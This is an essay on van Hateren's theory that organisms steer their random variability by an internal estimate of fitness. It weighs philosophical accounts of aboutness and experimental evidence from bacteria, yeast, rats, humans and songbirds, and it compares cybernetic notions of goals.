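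An organism that misreads a bad state as good varies too little, so its lineage stays in that state. In the model, if an organism at a distance of 10 has a fitness of 0.25 but an estimate of 1.8, its typical step is 1.9 instead of 10.4, and the share of well-matched offspring drops from 24% to about 0.4%. Misreading a good state as bad also does harm. If a perfectly matched organism has an estimate of 0.25, only about 37% of its offspring remain well matched.

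In van Hateren's example, a polar bear lives in a tropical zoo. Thick fur now lowers the bear's fitness, but the process that produces its internal estimate of fitness evolved in the cold and still treats keeping warm as beneficial. So an organism can have goals that are against its own interests. Van Hateren expects such goals to be temporary, because learning or selection should remove them, and suggests that a persistent mismatch would presumably end in extinction. That may be true of lineages, but an individual bear can spend its whole life with a mistaken estimate.

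### The claim that the estimate is about fitness

Van Hateren (2020), in *Constructing a Naturalistic Theory of Intentionality*, argues that a fitness estimate has a minimal form of intentionality, even in an organism without a mind. *Intentionality*, or *aboutness*, is the philosophical term for being about something, as a map is about a city or a thought is about a unicorn. It does not mean intending to do something. The word "estimate" might seem to assume intentionality from the start, because people make estimates, and they already have thoughts about what they are estimating. Van Hateren agrees that such an assumption would be circular, and tries to derive estimation from causes that involve no people.

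Van Hateren's derivation starts with an internal process whose output, x, only sets the amount of random change. This output has no built-in connection with fitness and could have come to track anything. Selection then favours organisms in which x happens to match fitness, because the random change that x controls raises an organism's later fitness only when the two match. The benefit of x therefore depends on the match, whereas fitness would still be the organism's expected rate of reproduction if there were no signal. Van Hateren concludes that x is about fitness, much as a forecast is about the weather, and that fitness is not about x.

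This helps separate an estimate from an effect. The starving cell makes copying errors because proofreading needs energy, and it would make them even if they only did harm. Another cell might have energy to spare but cut back on proofreading when a sensor detects a toxin. That response depends on a connection between the sensor and proofreading that could easily have been different, and that selection may have kept because it helped. The boundary isn't sharp, because if the starving cell's errors sometimes saved its lineage, selection could preserve and refine them until they became part of an estimate.

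But a match can be useful and one-sided without being about anything. A white coat hides a mountain hare only if the coat matches the snow, while the snow gains nothing from the match. Selection produced this match too, yet few people would say the coat is about snow. Van Hateren could answer that the coat contributes to survival directly, whereas x works only by changing how much other things vary. That difference is real, but it doesn't explain why working indirectly would make x about anything. A more promising difference is that the organism relies on x in place of something it cannot observe, whereas nothing in the hare uses the coat as a substitute for the snow.

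On van Hateren's account, the parts of the process get their aboutness from the whole. A bacterium's response to glucose contributes to x roughly as glucose contributes to f, so the response is about glucose. Selection should favour separate parts of this kind, because the organism then has to adjust only one part when one feature of the environment changes. A part can also be about something that does not exist, if it responds as though there were a danger when there is none.

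*Unveiling Emergence and Holism in Biology*, a sympathetic 2026 review, proposes loops in the brain as an example. They connect the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, with the cortex, which processes them, and they clearly carry information about the surroundings. To be part of a fitness estimate in van Hateren's sense, they would also have to help track the animal's prospects and control how much it varies at random.

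### Two rival accounts of error

Tracking theories, which van Hateren associates with the philosophers Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, hold that an internal state is about whatever it reliably indicates. Their standard difficulty is explaining error. On a dark night, a horse may trigger the state that cows usually trigger. If the state is about whatever triggers it, then it is about cows or horses in the dark, and it was correct when the horse triggered it. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and a tracking theory needs an extra condition to solve it. A bacterium in poisoned sugar water raises the same difficulty. Its signal indicates sugar quite reliably, so a simple tracking theory would count it as a correct report of sugar, not a mistaken estimate of fitness.

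Van Hateren replies that an estimator is only loosely tied to what triggers it at a given moment. Its parts for cows and for horses have different roles in the whole, and confusing the two animals once in poor light does not change those roles. If the animal doing the estimating confused them persistently and under all conditions, the roles might merge. This allows for error, but only because there is already something for the whole process to get right.

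Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander find that standard in the history of selection. *Forward-Looking Concept Functions and the Function/Accident Distinction* classes their accounts of function as backward-looking, because they identify a trait's function with what selection favoured it for. Applied to signals, this means that a signal is about whatever it had to correspond to for the mechanism to be selected. If selection kept the bacterium's signal because it was high when the cell was doing well, the signal is wrong in poisoned sugar water, however closely it tracks the sugar.

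Fodor objected that selection cannot distinguish between two things that have always had the same effect on fitness. If sugar and a harmless acid always occurred together in a bacterium's past, selection cannot determine which of them the bacterium's sensor is about. Van Hateren answers that an estimator has to work in circumstances that have not yet occurred, so selection should favour estimators that treat two things separately as soon as there are signs that they differ. That answer is reasonable for an animal that can learn, but the objection still holds for a bacterium with a single sensor that responds to the acid, because it never gets such a sign.

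Van Hateren objects that backward-looking theories rely on history, which is no longer there. A physical state leads to the next one in the same way however it came about, so past selection can't give a signal any causal power now beyond what its present structure gives it. A defender of Millikan can accept this. A perfect forgery of a banknote buys as much as a real one until somebody traces its origin, but it is a forgery all along. If aboutness is like being genuine money, it can depend on history without giving the signal any extra causal power now. Van Hateren's objection succeeds only if aboutness must have causal effects of its own, which is a further claim about the accuracy of the estimate.

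### The swampman

A thought experiment that the philosopher Donald Davidson introduced in 1987 challenges all of these views. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence the molecules there form an exact duplicate of a living person. This "swampman" walks and talks like the original but has no ancestors and no past. We can also imagine a swamp bacterium that forms in the same way. It has the same sensors and internal signal as an ordinary bacterium, and it varies in the same way when the signal is low.

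A tracking theory based only on present correlations applies equally to the two bacteria, and has the same difficulty explaining error in both. On the backward-looking view, the duplicate's signal is not about anything, because selection never favoured it for anything. The signal can't be wrong either, even when the cell is in poisoned sugar water and changes too little to escape. Millikan accepted this consequence. Van Hateren considers it a serious defect, since the two cells are physically identical and will behave identically in the same surroundings.

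On van Hateren's account, fitness concerns how an organism is likely to do from now on, so a duplicate in identical surroundings has the same fitness as the original. It also has the same internal process, related to fitness in the same way, so its signal is about fitness from the first moment. Past selection explains how ordinary organisms came to have such a signal, but it is not what makes the signal an estimate.

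This fits awkwardly with van Hateren's earlier argument (2015) that the estimate must refer to fitness because organisms without that connection would have been outcompeted. That reason doesn't apply to the duplicate. The two positions are compatible if a signal is an estimate because it matches fitness, and past selection is only evidence that ordinary signals do match it. But then the match must also determine what counts as an error.

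It can do so when the errors are limited. Suppose the duplicate is a polar bear that appears in the tropical zoo. It has no Arctic ancestors, yet its signal responds appropriately to hunger, injury and disease. Because the signal as a whole roughly follows the bear's fitness, the part that favours keeping warm can count as a mistake within an estimate that mostly works.

The difficulty comes when the whole signal fails, as it would for a duplicate bacterium in a pond where every cue misleads it. Its signal does not match its fitness and never has, so it is hard to see why the signal should count as a bad estimate of fitness rather than no estimate at all. An ordinary bacterium that drifted into the same pond would be in the same physical state, and van Hateren has to treat the two alike. His discussion of a brain in a vat, fed simulated experiences by a computer, suggests that aboutness survives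 such a failure for a while. That is understandable for an ordinary brain, whose estimates used to work, but the duplicate's signal never did.

A signal that doesn't match fitness now shouldn't count as an estimate of it merely because a better match would raise the organism's later fitness. In the comb simulation, mutation size depended on a property that had no bearing on fitness, and a better match would have helped there too. By that standard, the comb's signal would be an estimate of fitness, though a terrible one. Van Hateren in effect rejects that description, since he treats x and f as unrelated when the accuracy is close to zero.

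Van Hateren's account allows the swampman's signals to have meaning, but has trouble explaining how a signal could be wrong about everything. Millikan and Neander can explain complete error, but must deny that the swampman's signals mean anything. The choice between these accounts makes little difference for an ordinary bacterium in a familiar pond, because its signal, if it has one, is connected with fitness both historically and at present.

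## Whether living things steer their variability this way

Nobody has found a complete fitness estimator in an organism. Van Hateren acknowledged in 2021 that the process "has not yet been identified and investigated empirically", so its existence is unknown, but argued that ordinary physiology could produce it. In 2013, van Hateren thought it likely that wild organisms readily evolve practical ways to estimate their fitness, but left open how good those estimates are.

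If the estimate is spread across the whole organism, as *Consciousness results when communication modifies the form of self-estimated fitness* (2014) also assumes, researchers can't isolate it as they would a hormone, but they can look for its effects. Three tests help with this:

1. *Does variability fall as success rises?* This is the basic pattern that steered variability requires.
2. *Is the change undirected?* A random change should be no more likely to go in a helpful direction because that direction is helpful.
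3. *Does an internal estimate control the variability, or does success itself?* To show that an estimate is responsible, an experimenter has to separate the two, for instance by triggering the internal signal of hunger in a well-fed cell and checking whether the cell varies more.

Success means different things in different experiments. For a bacterium it is usually growth, which is close to fitness. For a rat it may be a sip of water, and for a person a few cents. These rewards are much more loosely connected to expected reproduction.

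### A two-way switch in E. coli

Kashiwagi, Urabe and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive Response of a Gene Network to Environmental Changes*, gave *E. coli* a problem that its inherited responses could not solve. They built a switch from two operons, groups of genes that a cell turns on and off together. One produced a green fluorescent protein and an enzyme that makes the nutrient glutamine. The other produced a red fluorescent protein and an enzyme that makes tetrahydrofolate, which cells need to build DNA. Each operon also produced a repressor that blocked the other, so a cell with plenty of repressor ended up either green or red.

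The researchers had removed the bacterium's own gene for making glutamine, so only green cells could do well in a medium without glutamine. A second medium supplied glutamine but contained a drug that disabled the bacterium's enzyme for making tetrahydrofolate. Red cells did well in this medium because the switch carried a mouse version of the enzyme that could make up for the loss. In a neutral medium, with glutamine and no drug, cells expressed both operons weakly.

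Kashiwagi and colleagues moved cells from the neutral medium to each of the starvation media and added an antibiotic that slowed growth, which let the repressors build up. The cells hardly changed in the first half hour, then shifted towards green in the medium without glutamine and towards red in the medium with the drug. When the researchers added the same antibiotic to the neutral medium, cells went either way at random.

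The cell counts suggest that the population changed partly because cells switched to the right state, and not only because a few cells already in it by chance multiplied. Between 0.5 and 2 hours after the move to the glutamine-free medium, the number of cells with a high ratio of green to red rose by about 15 million per litre, while the number with a low ratio fell by about 12 million. If the cells had only multiplied, the low-ratio count would not have dropped, so most of the increase must have come from cells that changed state. From 2 to 5 hours, switching and growth happened together, and by 7.5 hours the switching was almost complete. Kashiwagi and colleagues did not follow individual cells throughout, and they leave open how much each process contributed.

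To rule out an unknown pathway in *E. coli* that already connected each kind of starvation to one of the operons, the researchers swapped the two enzyme genes and left the rest of the switch unchanged. Each medium then turned on the opposite operon, which now carried the useful enzyme. The cells could also switch repeatedly. Over 16 days, one culture went from the neutral medium to the drug, then to the glutamine-free medium, then to the drug again, with a return to the neutral medium between each of these, and its cells adopted the appropriate state each time.

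Kashiwagi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which a cell's activity, A, rises with its growth rate. If m₁ and m₂ are the levels of the two operons' products, the model has the form

$$\frac{dm_1}{dt} = \frac{S(A)}{1+m_2^2} - D(A)\,m_1 + \eta_1,$$

with a matching equation for m₂. The first term is production, which the other operon's repressor reduces. The second is loss, mostly through dilution as the cell grows, and η₁ is random noise. Production and loss both speed up as activity rises, but at least some of the noise remains even when activity is very low.

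In an active cell, production and dilution quickly correct random deviations. Both are slow in a starving cell, so random deviations can push it out of its current state. If the cell happens to reach the state that relieves the starvation, its activity rises and the same corrections keep it there.

A simplified model without the second operon gives an idea of the size of this effect. In this model, a deviation from the resting level shrinks at rate D while noise of constant strength σ disturbs it, so the long-run variance is σ²/(2D). If starvation reduces D tenfold, the variance rises tenfold, even though the noise is no stronger.

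The experiment gives some support to this part of the model. By 7.5 hours, the spread of green-to-red ratios had narrowed by 72% in the medium with the drug and by 57% in the medium without glutamine. However, these figures measure the spread between cells, not the fluctuation of one cell over time, and the spread would also narrow if one kind of cell outgrew the rest.

Whether the changes were undirected is less clear. In the model, noise is as likely to push a cell the wrong way as the right way, and in one simulated run the cell went the wrong way first. Yet Kashiwagi and colleagues describe the early shift in the real population as unidirectional. If the cells were changing at random, many should have gone the wrong way before reaching the right state. Tracking single cells through the first two hours would show whether they did.

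In the model, the cell's activity controls how strongly noise affects it. Activity is more or less the success itself, so the model contains no estimate of fitness. Furusawa and Kaneko (2008), in *A Generic Mechanism for Adaptive Growth Rate Regulation*, argue that any growing cell with noisy genes and several stable states will behave this way. They simulated cells with 96 proteins and 32 metabolic substances, using a thousand randomly generated networks, and cells moved towards fast-growing states in all of them. The noise had to be moderate, because with too little, cells stayed in the first stable state they reached, and with too much they never settled.

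These simulations make it more plausible that living things vary more when they are doing badly, but they also weaken the case for an estimator. If the effect follows from growth and dilution alone, selection doesn't need to produce a signal that matches fitness. Slow growth weakens the corrections directly, without an estimate that could be mistaken. Van Hateren could reply that present growth is an imperfect guide to expected reproduction, since a cell can grow quickly in water that is slowly becoming toxic. But then almost any process that depends on growth would count as an estimate of fitness, which would remove the distinction between an estimate and an effect.

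A later model comes closer to what van Hateren needs. In Himeoka and Kaneko (2020), in *Epigenetic Ratchet*, a cell makes a "sensor protein" at a constant rate, and growth dilutes it. When growth is slow the protein accumulates, and above a threshold it triggers changes in the chemical marks that help set how active a gene is. With the values in their simulation, the average concentration of the sensor protein is

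$$P_s = \frac{100}{0.01+\mu},$$

where μ is the growth rate and its maximum is 1. The threshold in the successful runs is 200, so the marks start to change readily when growth falls below about half its maximum. They change very little when growth is fast.

Unlike activity in the earlier models, the sensor protein's level can fail to match how well the cell is growing. A fast-growing cell that made too much of the protein would keep changing needlessly, and a slow-growing cell that failed to make it would stay as it was. An experimenter could test this by adding or removing the protein without first altering growth. For now, the protein is only a variable in a simulation, and Himeoka and Kaneko do not identify a molecule that plays this role in a real cell.

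### Gene tuning in yeast

Freddolino, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic tuning of gene expression enables cellular adaptation*, tried a similar experiment with yeast. Yeast needs the gene URA3 to grow without uracil, one of the building blocks of RNA. The researchers put URA3 under the control of an artificial stretch of DNA, after removing every recognisable site where the cell's own regulatory proteins might bind. They placed the cells on plates without uracil and added a drug that blocks the URA3 enzyme, so only cells making a lot of the enzyme could grow.

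On ordinary plates, colonies appeared within a day or two. On the starvation plates, most cells did not grow for days, but about one in a thousand gradually formed colonies over the following days and weeks. With other control sequences, the proportion ranged from one in ten to one in 100,000. With a much lower dose of the drug, cells raised their URA3 expression within three to four hours.

In some strains, a copy of the control sequence driving URA3 on the matching chromosome drove a gene that was useless to the starving cells. URA3 expression rose more than that gene's expression, so the change was at least partly local to the gene the cells needed. Cells in the top 0.5 to 1% for URA3 levels before starvation were not substantially more likely to form colonies. Deleting GCN5, a gene involved in modifying the proteins that DNA winds around, almost abolished the effect, while deleting another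 gene, ASF1, increased it more than tenfold.

Mutation doesn't seem to be the main explanation either. Freddolino and colleagues sequenced eight populations that had begun to grow and examined the DNA around URA3. Five had no mutations there, two had mutations in only a minority of cells, and one had a duplicate copy of URA3 that might explain its growth. After a period with uracil, colonies also gradually lost their improved ability to grow on starvation plates, which would not normally happen if a mutation were responsible.

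Freddolino and colleagues propose that each gene adjusts its own expression, E, by the rule

$$\Delta E_t = k\,\mathrm{sgn}(\Delta F_t\,\Delta E_{t-1})+\eta,$$

where F is the cell's overall health, k is a fixed step size, η is noise and sgn gives the sign of the product. If expression has just risen and health has improved, the gene raises its expression again. If expression has risen and health has declined, the gene lowers it. In their simulations, a thousand genes following this rule at once bring the cell close to its best state.

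This is not steered variability as van Hateren defines it, because the rule uses the result of the last change to choose the direction of the next one, much as a swimming bacterium keeps its heading while conditions improve. Its noise also stays the same size as health improves.

The measurements don't show greater variability in starving cells. The researchers separated the cells with the highest URA3 levels from those with the lowest and timed how long the two groups took to become alike again. This took about 100 minutes in well-fed cells but 400 to 1,200 minutes in starving ones, so expression changed more slowly when the cells were doing badly. Part of the difference may come from growth, which dilutes old protein in well-fed cells.

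The evidence for the directional rule is also incomplete. URA3 levels kept rising in lineages that had been dividing for longer, and Freddolino and colleagues say competing explanations can't account for this. But if cells with more of the enzyme divide faster and pass on their high levels, the average could rise without a directional rule.

The proposal includes something like a fitness estimate. A central system would combine signs of nutrients, energy and stress, and signal to every gene whether the cell's health was improving. The researchers suggest the mTOR pathway, which regulates growth, as an example of a system that combines such information, but they did not show that it controls the changes in URA3.

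### Mutation under stress

The best-known mechanism by which stressed cells mutate faster is the SOS response of *E. coli*, in which the cell turns on a set of genes when its DNA is damaged. Some of these genes produce enzymes that can copy damaged stretches where the normal enzyme would stall, but that make many more mistakes.

This case largely meets the requirement that variation be random in direction. An early suggestion that starving bacteria mainly produce the mutations they need did not hold up, because mutations also increase in genes that make no difference to survival. Some parts of the genome mutate more readily than others, but not because a mutation there would help.

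Researchers can also separate the SOS response's internal signal from the stress that normally triggers it. Some mutant bacteria have the response permanently on and mutate faster even when nothing has damaged their DNA. Yet the signal reflects DNA damage, which is only one of many things that lower fitness.

Biologists disagree about whether the extra mutations are an adaptation. On one view, selection favoured cells that mutated more under stress because some of their descendants gained mutations that helped them survive it. On the other, the mutations are a by-product of emergency repair. A cell that can't finish copying its DNA will die, so selection would keep the error-prone enzymes even if every mistake they made was harmful.

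Both views predict that the cell regulates these enzymes, so showing that it does wouldn't settle the matter. A more useful test would compare the normal strain with one whose emergency enzymes got past damage equally well but made fewer mistakes. If the second strain adapted less well to new stresses over many generations, and lost out as a result, the mistakes themselves would be useful. Van Hateren's argument for an evolved estimate depends on the benefits of varying more at the right times, so it doesn't apply to these enzymes if their benefit comes entirely from repair.

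### Swimming bacteria compare conditions over time

Biologists understand the internal signal best in chemotaxis, the movement of cells along chemical gradients. According to *Inferring the Chemotactic Strategy of P. putida and E. coli*, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown were the first to quantify the runs and tumbles of *E. coli*, in the early 1970s, and found that the bacterium tumbles less often when it moves along a gradient.

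The timing of tumbles is random. *From Birds to Bacteria* reports that most studies find exponentially distributed run times, so the chance of a tumble in the next moment doesn't depend on how long the run has lasted. With an average run of one second, the chance is about 10% in each tenth of a second. If improving conditions lengthened the average run to two seconds, the chance would fall to about 5%.

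The new headings are less random than the simplest models assume. *Modeling E. coli Tumbles by Rotational Diffusion* notes that a cell tends to keep some of its previous direction after a tumble. This persistence alone doesn't steer the cell towards food. But one experiment found that cells turned less sharply when they were already moving along the gradient than when moving against it. According to *Inferring the Chemotactic Strategy*, no other known experiment had confirmed this. If this result is right, the signal affects the size of a turn as well as its timing.

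The bacterium favours a direction by prolonging runs that take it towards better conditions. It responds to improvement in those conditions rather than to how good they are, so a cell that has adjusted to uniformly rich water keeps tumbling.

*E. coli* clearly has an internal signal that is separate from success, because the signal guides it towards some chemicals that resemble sugars but that it cannot use as food. The signal can therefore be wrong, which is a requirement for being an estimate. But it tracks changes in particular chemicals, not the cell's expected reproduction.

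### Reaching, pressing and singing

In animals, the most relevant evidence comes from studies of movement. Dhawale, Smith and Olveczky (2017) compare variability in learning a skill to genetic variation in evolution, in that it supplies alternatives whose consequences determine which are kept.

*Reward-dependent modulation of movement variability* (2015) tested whether people vary their movements more when they fail. Participants made reaching movements and learned only whether each one had succeeded. Their reaches varied more when a reward was less likely, and changed most immediately after an unrewarded attempt.

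The experiment also included people with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures involved in selecting and learning actions. After a success, their reaches varied about as much as those of healthy participants, but after a failure, their variability increased less. Failure therefore makes movements more variable only when something in the brain registers it and passes on the effect, and the disease interferes with that process.

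Rats give a clearer picture of what this internal record might be. In *Adaptive Regulation of Motor Variability*, Dhawale, Miyamoto and colleagues (2019) trained rats to push a joystick towards a particular angle for water, and changed the angle once a rat had learned it. The rats made about three million attempts, according to *If it ain't broke, don't fix it*, an article from Harvard's engineering school. They varied their movements more after a poor run of results and less after a good one, and how much they varied them depended on the last 10 to 15 attempts.

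This suggests that a rat's variability depends on a running record of success, not just on the latest result. Suppose the record is a plain average over the last 12 attempts. A rat that succeeded in nine of them has an average of 75%, and a new failure that replaces an earlier success lowers it only to 67%. After the same failure, a rat with three successes out of 12 would vary much more on its next attempt.

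The link also depended on the task. When the target stayed in the same place over many sessions, the rats stopped adjusting their variability to recent results, and it changed only over several thousand attempts. This makes sense, because a few misses are probably bad luck if the target is fixed, but may mean it has moved again if it moves often. Dhawale and colleagues conclude that one process links variability to recent results, and a slower one adjusts the strength of that link to how uncertain the rewards are. So the same number of failures can lead to different amounts of variability, which is hard to explain if success controls variability directly.

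Brain recordings are consistent with this. In *Transition from predictable to variable motor cortex and striatal ensemble patterning*, rats had to find a new way of reaching for an object after repeated errors. Activity in two movement areas of the brain became more variable while they searched, and regular again once they found one that worked. The researchers also stimulated one of these areas, the motor cortex. Variable patterns of stimulation produced more variable movements than regular patterns did, so variable brain activity can cause variable movement.

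A study of seven mice learning to press a lever quickly, *Corticostriatal dynamics encode the refinement of specific behavioral variability during skill learning*, likewise found that the activity of individual brain cells became less variable over four days of training. The frequency of the presses, which determined the reward, also became less variable, but the duration of each sequence of presses became more variable. A single estimate that raised or lowered all random variation together would not produce this pattern.

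#### Is it exploration or lack of effort?

More variable movements after failure need not be a way of searching. Manohar, Chong and colleagues (2015) propose that the brain can reduce its own noise, but that doing so takes effort, which it makes when enough reward is at stake. On this view, a person who expects little reward moves less precisely because the extra precision isn't worth the effort.

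*Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control* tested the idea with eye movements, which became both faster and more accurate when the reward was larger. It also compared 19 people with Parkinson's disease to 22 people of similar age. Reward had a weaker effect on the patients' speed (p = 0.025), reaction time (p = 0.014) and error rate (p = 0.028). For the variability of where the eyes landed, the difference between the groups was only a trend (p = 0.077).

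The rat experiment is hard to explain by lower effort alone, because the rats stopped responding to recent failures when the target was fixed, even though the reward for each success was still water. But lower effort could well explain some of the extra variability in other experiments. Increasing variability in response to failure differs from varying more because of lower effort, much as a cell that reduces its proofreading in response to a signal differs from one that lacks the resources to proofread.

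Money is similarly ambiguous. In *Effect of Extrinsic Reward on Motor Plasticity during Skill Learning*, Yadav, Vassiliadis and colleagues (2025) trained 65 people to squeeze a device with a precise force. 21 people got no useful feedback, 23 learned whether each attempt had succeeded, and 21 learned this and also earned 8 cents per success. Early in training, the researchers used magnetic pulses over the brain to make a thumb muscle twitch, and the size of the twitches varied less in the group that earned money. This reduction was larger in people who described themselves as more sensitive to reward.

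So the value of success seems to matter as well as success itself, as one would expect if the brain estimates how well things are going. However, the paid group also learned faster, and the measurement came from a resting muscle, not from the movements people made during the task.

*Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* (Korbisch and Ahmed, 2026) reports a direct sign of an internal estimate. People reached for targets that gave a reward 0, 33, 66 or 100% of the time. Before they knew the outcome, they moved faster towards targets with a higher expected reward. Once they learned it, they sped up or slowed down in proportion to how much better or worse it was than expected. The brain therefore keeps an estimate of reward that can differ from the actual result, and the estimate affects movement. But this experiment links the estimate to speed, not to variability.

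People usually vary more when things go badly, but not always. *Punishment leads to greater sensorimotor learning but less movement variability* (Roth, 2024) reports that people who faced punishment varied their movements less than people who worked for rewards, yet learned more. Researchers still disagree about how useful the variability is. *Reinforcement drives within- not between-trial motor adaptation* (2026) found that people with more variable early movements learned faster in a task where they could correct themselves only between attempts, but described the wider question as unresolved.

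#### Do people vary at random?

In *The gradient of the reinforcement landscape influences sensorimotor learning* (Cashaback, Lao and colleagues, 2019), 120 people each made 450 reaches towards a target without seeing their hand. For 350 of these reaches, their only feedback was whether they had "hit" it. Unknown to them, the chance of a "hit" depended on the angle of the reach and was highest well to one side of the target.

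For 40 people, the chance of reward rose steeply as they reached further to one side, and 37 of them learned to shift their aim that way. For another 40, it rose more gently, and 29 learned to do so (p = 0.036 for the difference). The remaining 40 started where the chance of reward was low and rose steeply in one direction and gently in the other. Most of them moved in the steeper direction.

The best angles were three to six standard deviations from a person's usual reach. With a fixed aim and normal variability, a reach would land at least three standard deviations to the correct side only about once in 740 attempts. The learners must have moved their aim, not just scattered their reaches more widely around it.

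Cashaback and colleagues conclude that people use information about the local slope. That would make the change partly directed, but people could also move uphill without using the slope. An aim that wandered at random, but less where rewards were frequent, would tend to end up in the same place. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether people repeat a deviation that has just earned a reward or only make smaller changes after it.

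Van Hateren writes that variants of behaviour "will usually not be completely random", and applies the theory only to the part whose consequences an organism can't foresee. This restriction is reasonable, since an experienced tennis player doesn't try out every possible swing after a missed serve. But it makes the theory harder to test, because any directed change that an experiment finds can count as automatic skill. Researchers would need an independent way to separate that skill from the part the theory covers.

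Songbird brains partly allow such a separation. In zebra finches, one pathway carries the learned song and another adds variability, and both lead to the same area. *A neural circuit mechanism for regulating vocal variability during song learning* describes recordings from neurons in that area at different stages of song development. As the birds learned, the inputs that carried the song became stronger and more selective, while the inputs that added variability stayed the same. The song became more regular because the noise was weaker relative to the song inputs, as in Kashiwagi's model of *E. coli*. This shows how variability can fall with learning, but not that a moment-to-moment estimate of success controls it.

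The pathway that adds random variation to the song may also push it towards a better version. Tian, Warren and colleagues, in *Dynamic top-down biasing implements rapid adaptive changes to individual movements*, link signals from LMAN, the brain area at the end of this pathway, to rapid, adaptive changes in particular parts of the song. If the pathway does both, it changes the mean as well as the variance.

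### How the cases compare

Each signal that researchers have found tracks something narrow, such as DNA damage, a chemical gradient or the recent rewards in one task. Van Hateren's estimate would combine many such signals into one measure of how the organism is doing. An experiment could look for this estimate by lowering an animal's prospects in one respect, for example with a mild infection, and checking whether its behaviour becomes more variable in unrelated tasks, while controlling for weakness and lack of effort. None of the experiments in the table does this, so even those with favourable answers support only part of the proposed mechanism.

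| Case | Does variability fall as success rises? | Is the change undirected? | Does an internal estimate control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way switch in *E. coli* | Probably | Unclear: the early shift went one way | No: growth itself has the effect |
| Gene tuning in yeast | Not shown | No, if the proposed rule is right | Proposed but not identified |
| Mutation under stress | Yes, for some kinds of stress | Yes, as far as usefulness goes | A signal of DNA damage does |
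| Chemotaxis in *E. coli* | Tumbling falls while conditions improve | No: the cell prolongs good runs | A signal of chemical change does |
| Human reaching | Usually | Probably only in part | Probably, for reward in the task |
| Rats with a joystick | Yes, when the target keeps moving | Unclear | Probably: a record of recent rewards |
| Zebra finch song | It falls as the bird learns | Probably only in part | Not shown |

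## Whether a goal can exist without foresight

Steered variability can keep an organism in states where its fitness estimate is high, and van Hateren concludes that a high estimate is then a genuine goal of the organism. This step needs an argument, because many things spend most of their time in one state without having a goal.

*What does Maxwell's demon want from life?* makes the same point about physics. Excited systems tend to fall back to lower energy states, but the paper calls this an "as if" goal because the process simply unfolds, often as a consequence of statistics. Yet van Hateren's loop also favours a high estimate "purely for statistical reasons". He warns against taking "towards" too literally, since no single change has a preferred direction. So if the organism has a goal and the excited system does not, something other than statistics must explain the difference.

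### Five systems that favour a state

Five lifeless systems help show what that might be. Two of them are the thermostat and van Hateren's drop of ink, which can gather at the cold end of a tank. Water molecules knock the ink particles about, and do so harder where the water is warm because, as *Variational Modelling* (2014) explains, the molecules' average kinetic energy rises with temperature.

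The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described the third in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. It is a cart with one temperature sensor and one motor, and the motor runs faster when the sensor is warmer. The cart cannot steer, so only bumps and uneven friction change its heading. In a pen that is half warm and half cold, a cart that moves twice as fast in the warmth spends about two-thirds of its time in the cold. Braitenberg remarked that an observer would think it disliked warmth.

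W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat in the late 1940s. Each of its four units had a needle whose position determined the currents the unit sent to the others. Some sets of connections between the units held the needles near the centre, while others drove them to the ends of their range. When a needle strayed too far, a switch in its unit stepped to the next of 25 settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four switches had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, and they kept stepping until they reached one that held all the needles within bounds.

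Simulated annealing is a computer method for finding a good solution to a problem, where a number called the "energy" measures how poor each solution is. The program tries a random change to its current solution and accepts the change if it lowers the energy. If the change raises the energy by an amount Δ, the program accepts it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. A change that raises the energy by 1 has a 90% chance of acceptance when T is 10, but less than 0.01% when T is 0.1. The program can therefore leave a poor solution early in the search. *Free energy of a chemotactic model with nonlinear diffusion* (2017) uses the method to find the lowest-energy pattern for a population that follows a chemical signal. With T at zero throughout, the search ended sometimes in a central cluster and sometimes in a ring. When T started at 10 and fell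 to about 0.001, the search found a pattern with lower energy than either.

### Steering by error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow try to make purpose scientifically respectable by defining it through feedback. They first separate active behaviour, for which the object supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. Otherwise it is purposeless, which they equate with random.

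"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" focuses on purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the gap between an object's present state and its goal affects what it does next. A target-seeking torpedo behaves this way. A clock is not purposeful, because its orderly movement has no final condition, and a roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless.

Rosenblueth and colleagues' account allows for goals without foresight. A cat that runs to where a mouse is about to be is predicting, while an amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to, but they count both behaviours as purposeful. Their account does require correction, however, and random change does not obviously correct anything.

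The thermostat clearly fits this account. The ink does not, because its motion is passive, with all its energy coming from the water. Braitenberg's cart runs on its own battery, so it is active, but nothing in it compares the temperature with a target. An observer could still treat cold as the goal and speed as a response to error, since the definition depends on how behaviour "may be interpreted". Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that this definition is vague.

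The homeostat combines negative feedback with random change, which the 1943 paper classifies separately. With a good set of connections, the currents push a displaced needle back to the centre. With a bad set, the error moves the switch to a new setting but has no influence on whether that setting is better. Steered variability resembles the switch, because the error affects how much the organism changes but not in which direction. The paper's definition arguably covers steered variability, since distance from the goal does control the behaviour. But the paper's examples of feedback are corrections with a direction, and it lists random behaviour as the opposite of purposeful. Simulated annealing fits the definition more easily because, although its proposals are random, the program checks how each one changes the objective function before accepting it.

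### Coming back after a disturbance

The systems theorist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel identified goals by a pattern of behaviour, whatever produces it. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, take two features of this behaviour from their work. *Persistence* is returning to a path towards the goal after a deviation, and *plasticity* is finding such a path from many starting points.

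A ball in a bowl has both features, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side and returns there after a push. Nagel excluded it by also requiring a mechanism, such as the governor that regulates an engine's speed, that is independent enough that the behaviour is not just a law of nature at work. Babcock and McShea drop this requirement and accept the ball as minimally goal-directed. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, had already grouped thermostats and torpedoes with food-seeking organisms and evolution itself. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) points out that goal-directedness in this sense needs no intentions.

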